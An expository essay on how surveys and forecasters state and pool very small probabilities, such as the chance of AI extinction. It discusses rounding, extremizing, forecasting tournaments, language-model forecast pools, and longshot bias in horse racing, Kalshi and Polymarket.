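Many people round their probabilities, which makes forecasts less accurate even on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) replaced the numbers in 888,328 forecasts about world politics with coarser categories, like those that analysts express in words, and found that the coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. When people round a tiny probability to a whole percentage, the only likely answers are 0% and 1%, and which one they choose can decide the result of the survey.

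Some people answer 50% when they mean "don't know". People may also be drawn toward 50% because it is the middle of a scale from 0 to 100%. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people's reported beliefs drifted toward the center of the available range, and ruled out a misunderstanding of the task and a flaw in the payment scheme as causes.

*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific, reports that some respondents didn't take every question seriously and that some plainly contradicted themselves. Researchers can catch some of these respondents by asking for the probability of extinction from any cause and of extinction from AI, since the second can't be more likely than the first.

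The next table adds each kind of answer to the earlier example of a large survey in which everyone's considered view is 0.1% and errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds.

| Survey | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Everyone also rounds to the nearest whole percentage | 0.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone rounds, but nobody goes below 1% | 1.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
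| 4% of respondents answer at random between 0 and 100% | 2.3% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 10% of respondents answer 50% for "don't know" | 5.3% | 0.12% | 0.20% |

The 4% of respondents who answer carelessly give an average answer of 50%, which adds about two percentage points to the mean. Nobody would notice this on a question about an election, but here it makes the mean more than 20 times the considered view. The median hardly moves, because the careless answers shift the middle of the ranking by only a few places.

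This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the median of 2% in the XPT's public survey. In the example, about half the respondents would have to answer at random to lift the median from 0.1% to 2%. Rounding up is a better explanation, since it affects the typical respondent and can raise the median tenfold.

### Listing the ways something could happen

Surveys and reports on AI risk often break a catastrophe into separate routes, which can also change the total probability. Karger and colleagues warn forecasters about subadditivity, in which people give a set of outcomes a lower probability than its parts imply. Someone might put the chance of a war anywhere next year at 5% but, when asked about five regions separately, give each 2%. If wars in different regions are independent, those answers imply a total of 9.6%. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, a psychological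 account of how people judge probability, predicts such inconsistencies. Asking about routes one by one should therefore raise the total.

Telling people the probability of every route to an outcome can have the opposite effect. In experiments on the "unlikelihood effect", participants who learned these probabilities judged the outcome less likely than participants who didn't. The original explanation was that seeing a series of low numbers makes people think about why the outcome won't happen.

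In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect – and why?*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of participants who gave extremely low answers. They then ran six preregistered experiments to test whether people were misinterpreting the probabilities.

Suppose an outcome can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 12% chance. The correct total is 60%, but a person who averages the five numbers answers 12%, and a person who multiplies them answers 0.0025%. If one respondent in ten multiplies and the rest add correctly, the median stays at 60% and the mean falls to 54%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 33%. This mistake therefore has a large effect on pooling methods that are sensitive to very low answers. Multiplying is correct when all the steps must happen, as in Bates's six stages, but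 not when any single route is enough. If a questionnaire doesn't make clear which case applies, some respondents will multiply and others will add.

### Do people overestimate rare events?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how people state very small probabilities. According to *Cognitive uncertainty*, people treat unlikely events as more likely than they are, and likely events as less likely, whether they are choosing between gambles, revising their beliefs, or answering surveys about subjects such as the stock market and inflation.

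If this compression shrinks log odds toward zero, it has its largest relative effect on the smallest probabilities. Shrinking log odds by 30% raises 10% to 18%, but it raises 0.1% to 0.79%, a nearly eightfold increase. Multiplying the answers' log odds by 1.43 would reverse this, so compression is a reason to extremize away from 50%, even for rare events. However, nobody has measured the amount of compression for a question like AI extinction, and a modest error in the factor changes very small probabilities a lot.

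Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) review studies in which people give rare events too much weight in one-time decisions with stated probabilities, but too little in repeated decisions where they learn from results. They argue that two sources of error can explain both this conflict and the one between overconfidence and underconfidence.

*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* suggests that people overestimate rare events because of error in their judgments, and underweight them when choosing because they rely on small samples. A 1% event will be absent from a sample of 20 cases 82% of the time, so someone who goes by the last 20 cases will usually behave as if it couldn't happen. In the paper's field study of suicide bombings, people believed immediately after an attack that the risk had fallen, yet acted more cautiously.

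Karger and colleagues describe tiny probabilities as unstable because people tend to ignore them until a question brings them to mind, and then give them too much weight. Few people seem to name AI as a threat unprompted. In surveys cited by Rethink Priorities that asked an open question about threats, about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. A survey that asks directly about AI extinction therefore makes most respondents consider something they wouldn't have raised themselves.

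How easily people can picture an event may affect the probability they give it. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case in which the suspect's DNA matched the evidence. They gave more weight to the possibility that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

These findings suggest that a member of the public who answers a direct question about AI extinction is more likely to overstate a tiny probability than to understate it. They don't support the same conclusion about people who work on the subject and have considered the number many times. They also can't show that a particular survey result is too high, because the experiments all used events with a known frequency or questions with an agreed right answer.

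### Testing formats on questions with known answers

Researchers can at least test which ways of asking work best when the answers are known, and format clearly matters in such tests. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, knew the right answers because they controlled what information each participant saw. Ordinary people could be highly accurate, depending on how the researchers asked, and did well when they drew a whole distribution on a screen. But those participants had seen the relevant data, which nobody has for AI extinction.

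For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, because percentages need decimals. It advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format because some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. If people also mistake a larger X for a larger risk when they fill in the X themselves, the most worried respondents could give some of the lowest probabilities. Researchers could check for this mistake by converting each answer into a frequency and asking the respondent to confirm it.

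Karger and colleagues propose another approach, in which researchers name the probability and forecasters supply the quantity, so forecasters don't have to estimate a tiny probability. For example, a forecaster would give the number of deaths from some cause that has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared this format with asking for the probabilities of fixed ranges, and found this format more reliable. Greater reliability means less noise, but the answers can still be systematically wrong.

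Karger and colleagues also recommend scoring forecasters with a logarithmic penalty instead of the more common squared penalty, the Brier score. Under the Brier score, a person who believes 0.1% but reports 1% loses as much on average as one who believes 50% but reports 50.9%, while under the logarithmic penalty the first person loses about 40 times as much as the second.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on ways of asking for low and moderate probabilities. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, who were answering more accurately in some formats than in others. Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

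Karger tried one of the methods on Rodriguez, the interviewer, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The real figure is about 1 in 50,000, so one example cut the error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. The example raised Rodriguez's estimate, whereas the list in the public survey was associated with a very large drop in estimates.

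One person's guess proves little, but it shows that known risks can help someone find the right part of the scale. A proper test would need events with a wide range of frequencies, because if every event were rarer than 1 in 100,000, a format that merely lowered all answers would look accurate.

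## Forecasting tournaments and the accuracy of pooled low forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, people forecast events whose outcomes will be known within months or years. Researchers can then pool the same forecasts in several ways and compare each result with what happened. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world politics between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question from September 2011 was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership within four months, which it did not.

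### Fitted factors on political questions

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. They took the geometric mean of the odds and extremized it. With the extremizing factor that best fitted the outcomes, this method was more accurate than several widely used pooling methods.

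This formula is among those that, as Lichtendahl and colleagues point out, leave out the base rate, so it always extremizes away from 50%. Even ordinary political questions can have a base rate well below 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) splits the Brier score (the squared penalty, where lower is better) into three parts for forecasts by superforecasters. The uncertainty of the questions was 0.152, which is the score of someone who always gives the overall frequency of the event. Averaging log odds reduced this by 0.048 by separating likely events from unlikely ones, but poor calibration added 0.025, for a final score of 0.128.

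An uncertainty of 0.152 means that one of the two answers was right about 81% of the time. If that answer was "no", the base rate was about 19%. Extremizing away from 50% would then lower a pooled forecast of 30%, even though the forecasters' evidence had raised it above that rate.

### Fitted factors on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast without betting money. In an early comparison of pooling methods on about 850 of its resolved questions, averaging log odds beat both the median and the mean of probabilities, but extremizing by a fixed factor made the forecasts slightly worse. At Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla then tried a smaller factor, 1.5, and the extremized pool was more accurate than the unextremized one.

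One objection to extremizing is that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards, so a factor that suited the early questions could be too large for later ones. The analyst who made the early comparison repeatedly fitted the factor to the latest 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from ordinary averaging of log odds. Metaculus forecasters can also see one another's forecasts, so their forecasts contain less of the separate evidence that extremizing is meant to recover.

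Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* takes the extremizing factor from theory instead of fitting it to data. Neyman and Roughgarden had looked for the factor that does best under the worst-case spread of evidence among forecasters, assuming each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. The factor depends on the number of forecasters and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. The table shows how it did on 899 Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts given more weight.

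| Pool | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized away from 50%, factor fitted to the outcomes (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized away from 50%, factor from theory | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized away from 36%, factor from theory | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

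The factor from theory did about as well as the fitted one, which is good evidence that the benefit of extremizing on these questions wasn't only hindsight. Using the base rate brought a further improvement of about the same size. However, the base rate of 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Sevilla found some evidence that this share had been fairly stable, so a forecaster could have made a reasonable guess at it.

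The weights mattered more than the choice between probabilities and log odds. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean of probabilities by 0.016, from a score of 0.138 with equal weights. Switching the weighted pool to log odds improved it by only another 0.006. A survey that collects everyone's answer once can't benefit from favoring recent forecasts.

None of these factors carries over directly to an AI catastrophe. Applying a factor of √3 to a pooled forecast of 1% gives 0.035% if the reference point is 50%, 0.053% if it is 36%, and 5.2% if the forecasters started from a base rate of 0.1%. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data, and suspected that a group should extremize less when its members disagree less, because they probably share more of their evidence.

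Metaculus also provides some evidence of inflation. According to the analyst who made the early comparison, its users tended to overestimate the chance that something newsworthy would happen. This may be why the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. The mean of the probabilities is always lower when forecasters disagree, so it would have partly offset their overestimates.

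### Which errors each pool removes

A better score doesn't show whether a pool removed noise or combined separate evidence. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tried to separate these effects using four years of data from the Good Judgment Project. They used only yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and worded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

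Like the partial-information model described earlier, the bias-information-noise model assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals, the true total, is positive. Each forecaster adds up some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones to get their own total. Bias is the average gap between the forecaster's total and the true total, and information is the covariance between the two. Noise is the variance of the forecaster's total minus that covariance. Forecasters in the model don't know about their own bias and noise, so they state probabilities as if they had none.

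Researchers can estimate these quantities only after the outcomes of many questions are known. They estimate them once for individual forecasters and once for a pool, which they treat as another forecaster, and then calculate how much of the improvement in the Brier score came from the change in each quantity. The next table summarizes the results for untrained people who worked alone.

| Pool | Noise | Bias | Information |
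|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Much lower | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Median or heavily trimmed mean | Much lower | Little change | Slightly lower |
| Average on the probit scale | Much lower | Little change | Little change |
| Bayesian pool that allows for noise and separate evidence | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Prediction market | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Probit average recalibrated on past outcomes | Lower | Lower | Higher |

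For the mean of probabilities, lower noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but greater bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias was mostly the pull toward 50% that noise causes near the ends of the scale. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 didn't remove it, which is consistent with the earlier noise example. The probit average, a close relative of the geometric mean of odds, corrected most of this pull and didn't require choosing how much to trim.

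Forecasters can't disagree very widely unless some of their forecasts are noisy, so the Bayesian pool treats extreme disagreement as a sign of noise and averages over the possible explanations for the rest. It also needs a base rate. The project hadn't collected one, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used 50%. When most of the crowd had worked as a team, this pool did worse than the probit average because it counted some of the remaining noise as separate evidence. Recalibration on past outcomes sometimes did the same.

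The prediction market reduced error more than any other pool that didn't learn from past outcomes, but the comparison covers only one year and its results are uneven. Among superforecasters, the differences between averages and more complex pools were small and not statistically significant, except shortly before a question closed. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues infer that most disagreement among superforecasters was noise, which favors plain averaging over extremizing their forecasts. However, these superforecasters worked together and shared evidence, and most of their questions were about politics.

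The best correction also depended on how far away the outcome was. Close to the outcome, attentive forecasters had seen news that others had missed, and combining it made pools more accurate. Further away, forecasters were about equally ignorant, and reducing bias and noise helped more. For long-range forecasts, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone a relevant base rate and averaging their answers on the probit scale. However, the longest horizon they studied was about 60 days. Forecasters of AI catastrophe this century may also have little news that others lack, but they don't agree on a base rate.

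The analysis can't distinguish between tiny probabilities. To avoid infinite values, it replaced every forecast of exactly 0 with 1%. It also added a little random noise to every forecast to make the estimation work, enough to move a typical 1% forecast to between about 0.6% and 1.7%. Neither step matters much for the average score, but a forecaster who answered 0 for an event they thought had a 0.01% chance would count as having said 1%.

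### Finding the base rate from the forecasters

Extremizing away from a base rate requires knowing the base rate. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate it by asking each person to also guess the average forecast of everyone else.

People with private evidence expect others to have seen some of it, but not all. Someone whose evidence raised their probability will therefore guess that the others are lower, and someone whose evidence lowered it will guess that the others are higher. Only a person who has learned nothing beyond the base rate expects the others to agree with them on average. Peker and Wilkening fit a straight line to the guesses,

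guess = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast,

and find the point where guess and forecast are equal, which is β₀/(1 − β₁). They then extremize the mean forecast away from that point.

Suppose β₀ is 0.6% and β₁ is 0.4. Someone who answers 5% expects the others to average 2.6%, and someone who answers 0.2% expects 0.68%. The line gives a base rate of 0.6%/(1 − 0.4), or 1%. If the group's mean is 2%, its evidence has on balance raised the probability above 1%, and the method raises the estimate above 2%.

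Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks, in which people judged scientific statements, whether a US state's largest city is its capital, the prices of artworks, and trivia about the American football draft. The method produced better-calibrated forecasts than several alternatives, including others that use people's guesses about the group. A majority can easily be wrong on these tasks, so they suit a method designed for misleading starting points.

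The estimate would be sensitive to small errors when probabilities are tiny. In the example, an error of half a percentage point in β₀ would move the estimated base rate to 0.17% or 1.8%, and rounding guesses to whole percentages could easily cause an error that large. The method also assumes that everyone shares one base rate, which is doubtful for AI.

Readers of Sevilla's post proposed other sources for the base rate. One was the crowd's earlier forecast on the same question, so that only news since then would count as new evidence. Another was the pooled forecast of people trained in calibration who know little about the subject, which would serve as the base rate for the experts. The second could be tried on AI risk, but it would treat every difference between the groups as expert knowledge, including any error the experts share.

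Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, use the shape of the distribution of forecasts instead. A small group that disagrees strongly with everyone else gives the distribution a long tail on its side. Their pool is

log odds = a + b × (log odds of the mean forecast) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3),

where past outcomes determine a, b and c. If dissenting minorities have usually been right, c is positive and the pool moves toward them. If they have usually been wrong, it moves away. Because the formula takes the mean before converting to log odds, a single answer of 0 doesn't force the result to zero. Powell and colleagues found that it outperformed competing pools on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge forecasts.

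Near zero, however, the adjustment can move the pool in an unexpected direction. Forecasts of rare events are skewed upward because they can't go below zero, so the formula subtracts the skewness of a beta distribution with the same mean and variance. For the five forecasters who answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%, the skewness is 1.5, but the matching beta distribution has a skewness of 3.0. The excess is therefore negative, which the method treats as a sign of a dissenting minority below the rest, even though the obvious dissenter is the forecaster at 20%. A value of c learned from political questions could then push the pool away from that forecaster when it was meant to give them more weight.

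### What scores can reveal about tiny probabilities

A pool can have an excellent average score and still be wrong by a factor of ten on rare events. Suppose the right probability is 1% and the pool gives 0.1%. The expected increase in the Brier score is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008.

The best and worst pools in the Metaculus table differ by 0.016, about 200 times the effect of this tenfold error on a pool's score. Even if a pool made the error on every question, it would hardly show in a table with three decimal places.

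The logarithmic penalty is much more sensitive. Its expected increase is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014.

But nearly all of that penalty applies only when the event happens, and in most small tests it doesn't happen. In 100 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance of no event at all. A pooled forecast of 0.1% would then score better than the correct forecast of 1%, with a total penalty of 0.10 against 1.01. If one event happened, the correct forecast would score better, with a total penalty of 5.6 against 7.0.

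Counting events has the same difficulty. To rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 299 independent questions with no events, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. If one event happens, ruling out 1% takes 473 questions. Suppose a tenth of the 899 Metaculus questions had pooled forecasts near 1%. If none of those 90 events happened, the data would still be compatible with a rate as high as 3.3%.

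Tournament questions are also not independent, since a single war or financial crisis can settle ten of them at once. If 300 questions fell into 30 groups whose members always resolved together, they would provide only 30 independent tests. Even if every question's event had a 1% probability, there would be a 74% chance that none occurred.

Results of published comparisons tend to depend mostly on forecasts in the middle of the probability scale. Sevilla's comparison averages over all 899 questions and doesn't report separately how often events with forecasts below 5% happened. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) group their language-model system's forecasts by size in *AIA Forecaster*, and find that extremizing helped most between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. They also note that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024. Lowering a forecast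 from 49.7% to 38.1% for an event that doesn't happen improves it by 0.102, or about 4,200 times as much. Extremizing's success in such tests therefore gives almost no support for turning 1% into 0.035%.

### Low forecasts of AI progress

The XPT, with 169 participants, provides some direct evidence that pooled forecasts about AI can be too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved when the institute first checked. The table gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts had assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

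| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is evidence against the 2.3% forecast, but it doesn't prove by itself that the forecast was deflated, because an event with that probability should still happen about once in 43 times. The result would have been almost nine times as likely if the right probability had been 20%. However, people tend to pick the most surprising of the 38 resolved questions as their example, which makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears. If all 38 had concerned independent events with a 2.3% probability, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one happening.

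The other three results make chance a less convincing explanation, but how much less depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If one surprise about the pace of AI produced them all, they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. The joint chance could then be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

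An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by the most, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The error wasn't universal, since Metaculus forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated. Both contests included the MATH benchmark, so their results aren't fully independent evidence.

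XPT participants overestimated progress in some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Low forecasts therefore often favored the correct outcome, but we can't tell from this whether 1% or 0.1% would have been more accurate.

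Pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. The median also couldn't correct the error about AI that most participants shared. Extremizing by a factor of √3, which moves forecasts away from 50%, would have lowered the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad to 0.15%.

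Underestimating AI's abilities is also different from underestimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Faster progress may leave less time to make systems safe, but a forecaster could have expected fast progress and still thought it safe. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions held different views on long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

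That result gives no reason to weight the long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-range risk, because participants varied little in skill. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, on a small set of similar questions. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts overall, but less accurate on the AI questions.

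More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts' figure by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.

### Pools of language-model forecasts

Researchers now also pool forecasts from language models, which can answer the same question many times at little cost. In the system built by Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten copies of a model search the news separately and each give a probability. Another copy looks for disagreements among the ten and searches again to resolve them. The system then moves the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1.

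On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, a single run had a Brier score of 0.118. The mean and the median of ten runs both scored 0.114, and extremizing the mean by √3 lowered the score to 0.108. The median superforecaster answer scored 0.111 on the same questions, which was not significantly different from the full system's score. On a separate set of questions from a prediction market, most of the gain from averaging came from the first five runs, as expected if averaging removes random variation but leaves errors common to all the runs.

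Alur and colleagues attribute the benefit of extremizing to hedging, which they think probably results from training on human feedback. A model may answer 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% for something practically certain, because something unexpected could happen. In hindsight, the best extremizing factor was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for superforecasters. A factor fitted to the outcomes of a different set of questions also helped, but less than a factor of √3 did.

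Language models' forecasts are sometimes overconfident rather than too cautious. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast Manifold questions without searching the web. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and averaging log odds did worse than either. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Scoring worse than that requires confident mistakes, so pushing the pooled forecasts further from 50% would probably have made them worse. Alur and colleagues' system also did worse than a constant 50% without search, scoring 0.361 on 64 live market questions, compared with 0.100 with search. The right correction can therefore depend on whether a model has current evidence.

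Douven also trained a simple statistical model on earlier questions to weight the 15 models' forecasts. It scored 0.241, slightly better than always answering 50%. It gave larger weights to models whose errors differed from the others', and the weights had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled probability. A model with a consistent and distinctive error can be useful in this way, while one that repeats the others' errors adds little. But almost half of the test events happened, so the experiment can't show whether the weights would work for rare ones.

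Whether these systems should average probabilities or log odds remains unsettled. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the mean of several runs never scores worse than the separate runs do on average, under both the Brier score and the logarithmic penalty. Averaging log odds helped on some questions but not consistently. It has a practical advantage when a run fails, because the system records failed runs as 50%. If four runs answer 1% and a fifth fails, the mean is 10.8%, while averaging log odds gives 2.5%. Dropping the failed run would give 1%, so with either method a technical fault raises the forecast for a rare event.

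Researchers also disagree about how language models compare with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual bots on the Metaculus leaderboard. It also questions claims that models match superforecasters if those claims are based on questions that had already resolved, because a model's searches can turn up pages written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that such leaks affected about 1.65% of their search results and changed the score by less than 1%.

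A fixed correction may fail for tiny probabilities even if it works well on average. If a cautious model outputs 5% for an event with a 0.1% chance, extremizing by √3 gives 0.61%, still about six times the true probability. The fitted factor of 2.27 gives 0.13%, which is close, but it would also turn a correct forecast of 1% into 0.003%.

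## What betting records show about cheap contracts

Tournaments contain too few rare events to test tiny probabilities, but betting markets produce very large numbers of cheap contracts. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay out less than 5% of the time, they are overpriced on average and their buyers lose money. The size of the loss measures how far the price was from the event's actual frequency.

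### The racetrack record

In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), Griffith compared the share of money bet on horses at given odds with the percentage of those horses that won, and found a favorite-longshot bias. Griffith's later note, *A Footnote on Horse Race Betting*, reports that McGlothlin repeated the study in 1956 and confirmed the result. Ali later found the same pattern in more than 20,000 races.

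In the US races from 1992 to 2001 that Snowberg and Wolfers studied, bets at middling odds lost about 18% of the stake on average, and bets at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%. The table converts those losses into win rates, treating all odds of 100 to 1 or longer as exactly 100 to 1.

| Odds | Win rate needed to break even | Actual win rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 16.4% | 18% |
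| 9 to 1 | 10% | 8.2% | 18% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99% | 0.39% | 61% |

The track's cut accounts for part of the loss at each level of odds. If it accounts for the entire 18% loss at middling odds, horses at 100 to 1 should win 0.81% of the time, which is about twice as often as they actually win.

This factor of two may not apply outside racetracks. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) attributes the bias to the tracks, which mislead uninformed bettors and profit by taxing the people who bet against those bettors. If that is right, an exchange with no such scheme could have a much smaller bias.

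### Kalshi

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. The data include each contract's last price before the market closed and, where people had traded, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices, about two-thirds of which were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

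Events with higher-priced contracts happened more often, and prices became more accurate as contracts neared closing. But buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

The average return on all contracts was about −20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader lost went to another. The average is negative because it counts every contract equally, whatever its price. Suppose an event has a 3% chance and its contract trades at 5 cents. The buyer loses 40% on average, and the person who pays 95 cents for the other side gains 2.1%. The average of these two returns is −19%.

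Part of the 60% loss may come from Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent. Buyers who pay 1 cent for a contract with a 0.1% chance of paying out lose 90% of their money on average. Nearly 30% of the prices in the sample come from the last trade before closing, when many outcomes are almost certain not to happen.

Bürgi and colleagues could also see who had made each offer. A "maker" posts an offer and waits, and a "taker" accepts an existing one. Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%. Takers pay a worse price, and only takers paid fees in this period. The fees alone would cost the buyer of a fairly priced 5-cent contract about 6%. Takers also bought more than half of the cheap contracts. But makers lost money on cheap contracts too, so fees and impatience can't fully explain the losses.

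To explain the losses on both sides, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree and their average belief is slightly too close to 50%. If the true probability is π, the average belief is

π + β(0.5 − π).

Values of β between 0.06 and 0.12 fitted the data best, and the model uses 0.09. With β at zero, the model predicts that makers profit most on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of what happened.

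Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and it is small in percentage points, but it is large relative to small probabilities. The formula turns a true probability of 20% into an average belief of 22.7%, 1% into 5.4%, and 0.1% into 4.6%, which is 46 times too high.

However, the model is poor evidence for a distortion of that size. It was fitted to ten price bands, the lowest of which covers 1 to 10 cents. It also assumes that traders' beliefs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, whatever the true probability. For an event with a 1% chance, about 31% of the traders in the model would assign it a probability below zero. The formula is a convenient description of prices in general and shouldn't be used to correct a probability of 0.1%.

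### Three answers from the same Polymarket trades

The largest study of cheap contracts has three different results, depending on the averaging method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They compared each purchase price with what the contract would have paid if held until the market resolved, excluding fees.

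Polymarket groups related contracts into events. A presidential election, for example, is one event with a separate contract for each candidate, and each share in a contract pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The table gives the average return on shares bought for less than 10 cents.

| Method | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the money spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
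| Give each contract equal weight | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Give each event equal weight | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An invented example shows how the same trades can produce all three. Suppose every share costs 5 cents, and there are 100 small events with one contract each and 10 large events with 30 contracts each.

| | Small events | Large events |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | 100 | 300 |
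| Contracts that pay out | 6 | 12 |
| Money spent on each contract | $1 | $10 |
| Return | +20% | −20% |

Of the 400 contracts, 18 pay out. At 5 cents each, buyers need 20 payouts to break even, so the return is −10% when contracts are weighted equally. When events are weighted equally, the return is +16%, because the 100 small events outweigh the 10 large ones. The return on all the money spent is −19%, because buyers spent $3,000 on the large events and only $100 on the small ones.

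Something similar happened on Polymarket. Only 0.7% of events had 26 or more contracts, but these events contained 15% of the contracts and attracted 22% of the money spent on cheap shares. Their contracts returned −34% on average. The relationship between the number of contracts in an event and their return isn't steady, though, since contracts in events with two to five contracts returned +40%.

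Which of the three figures to use depends on the purpose. The pooled return describes what happened to buyers' money. A person who picks a cheap contract at random from the site should expect the equal-contract return. A question about human extinction would probably stand alone, so its closest comparison is the 198,231 events with a single contract. Cheap shares in those events returned −2.3%, so their prices were only slightly too high.

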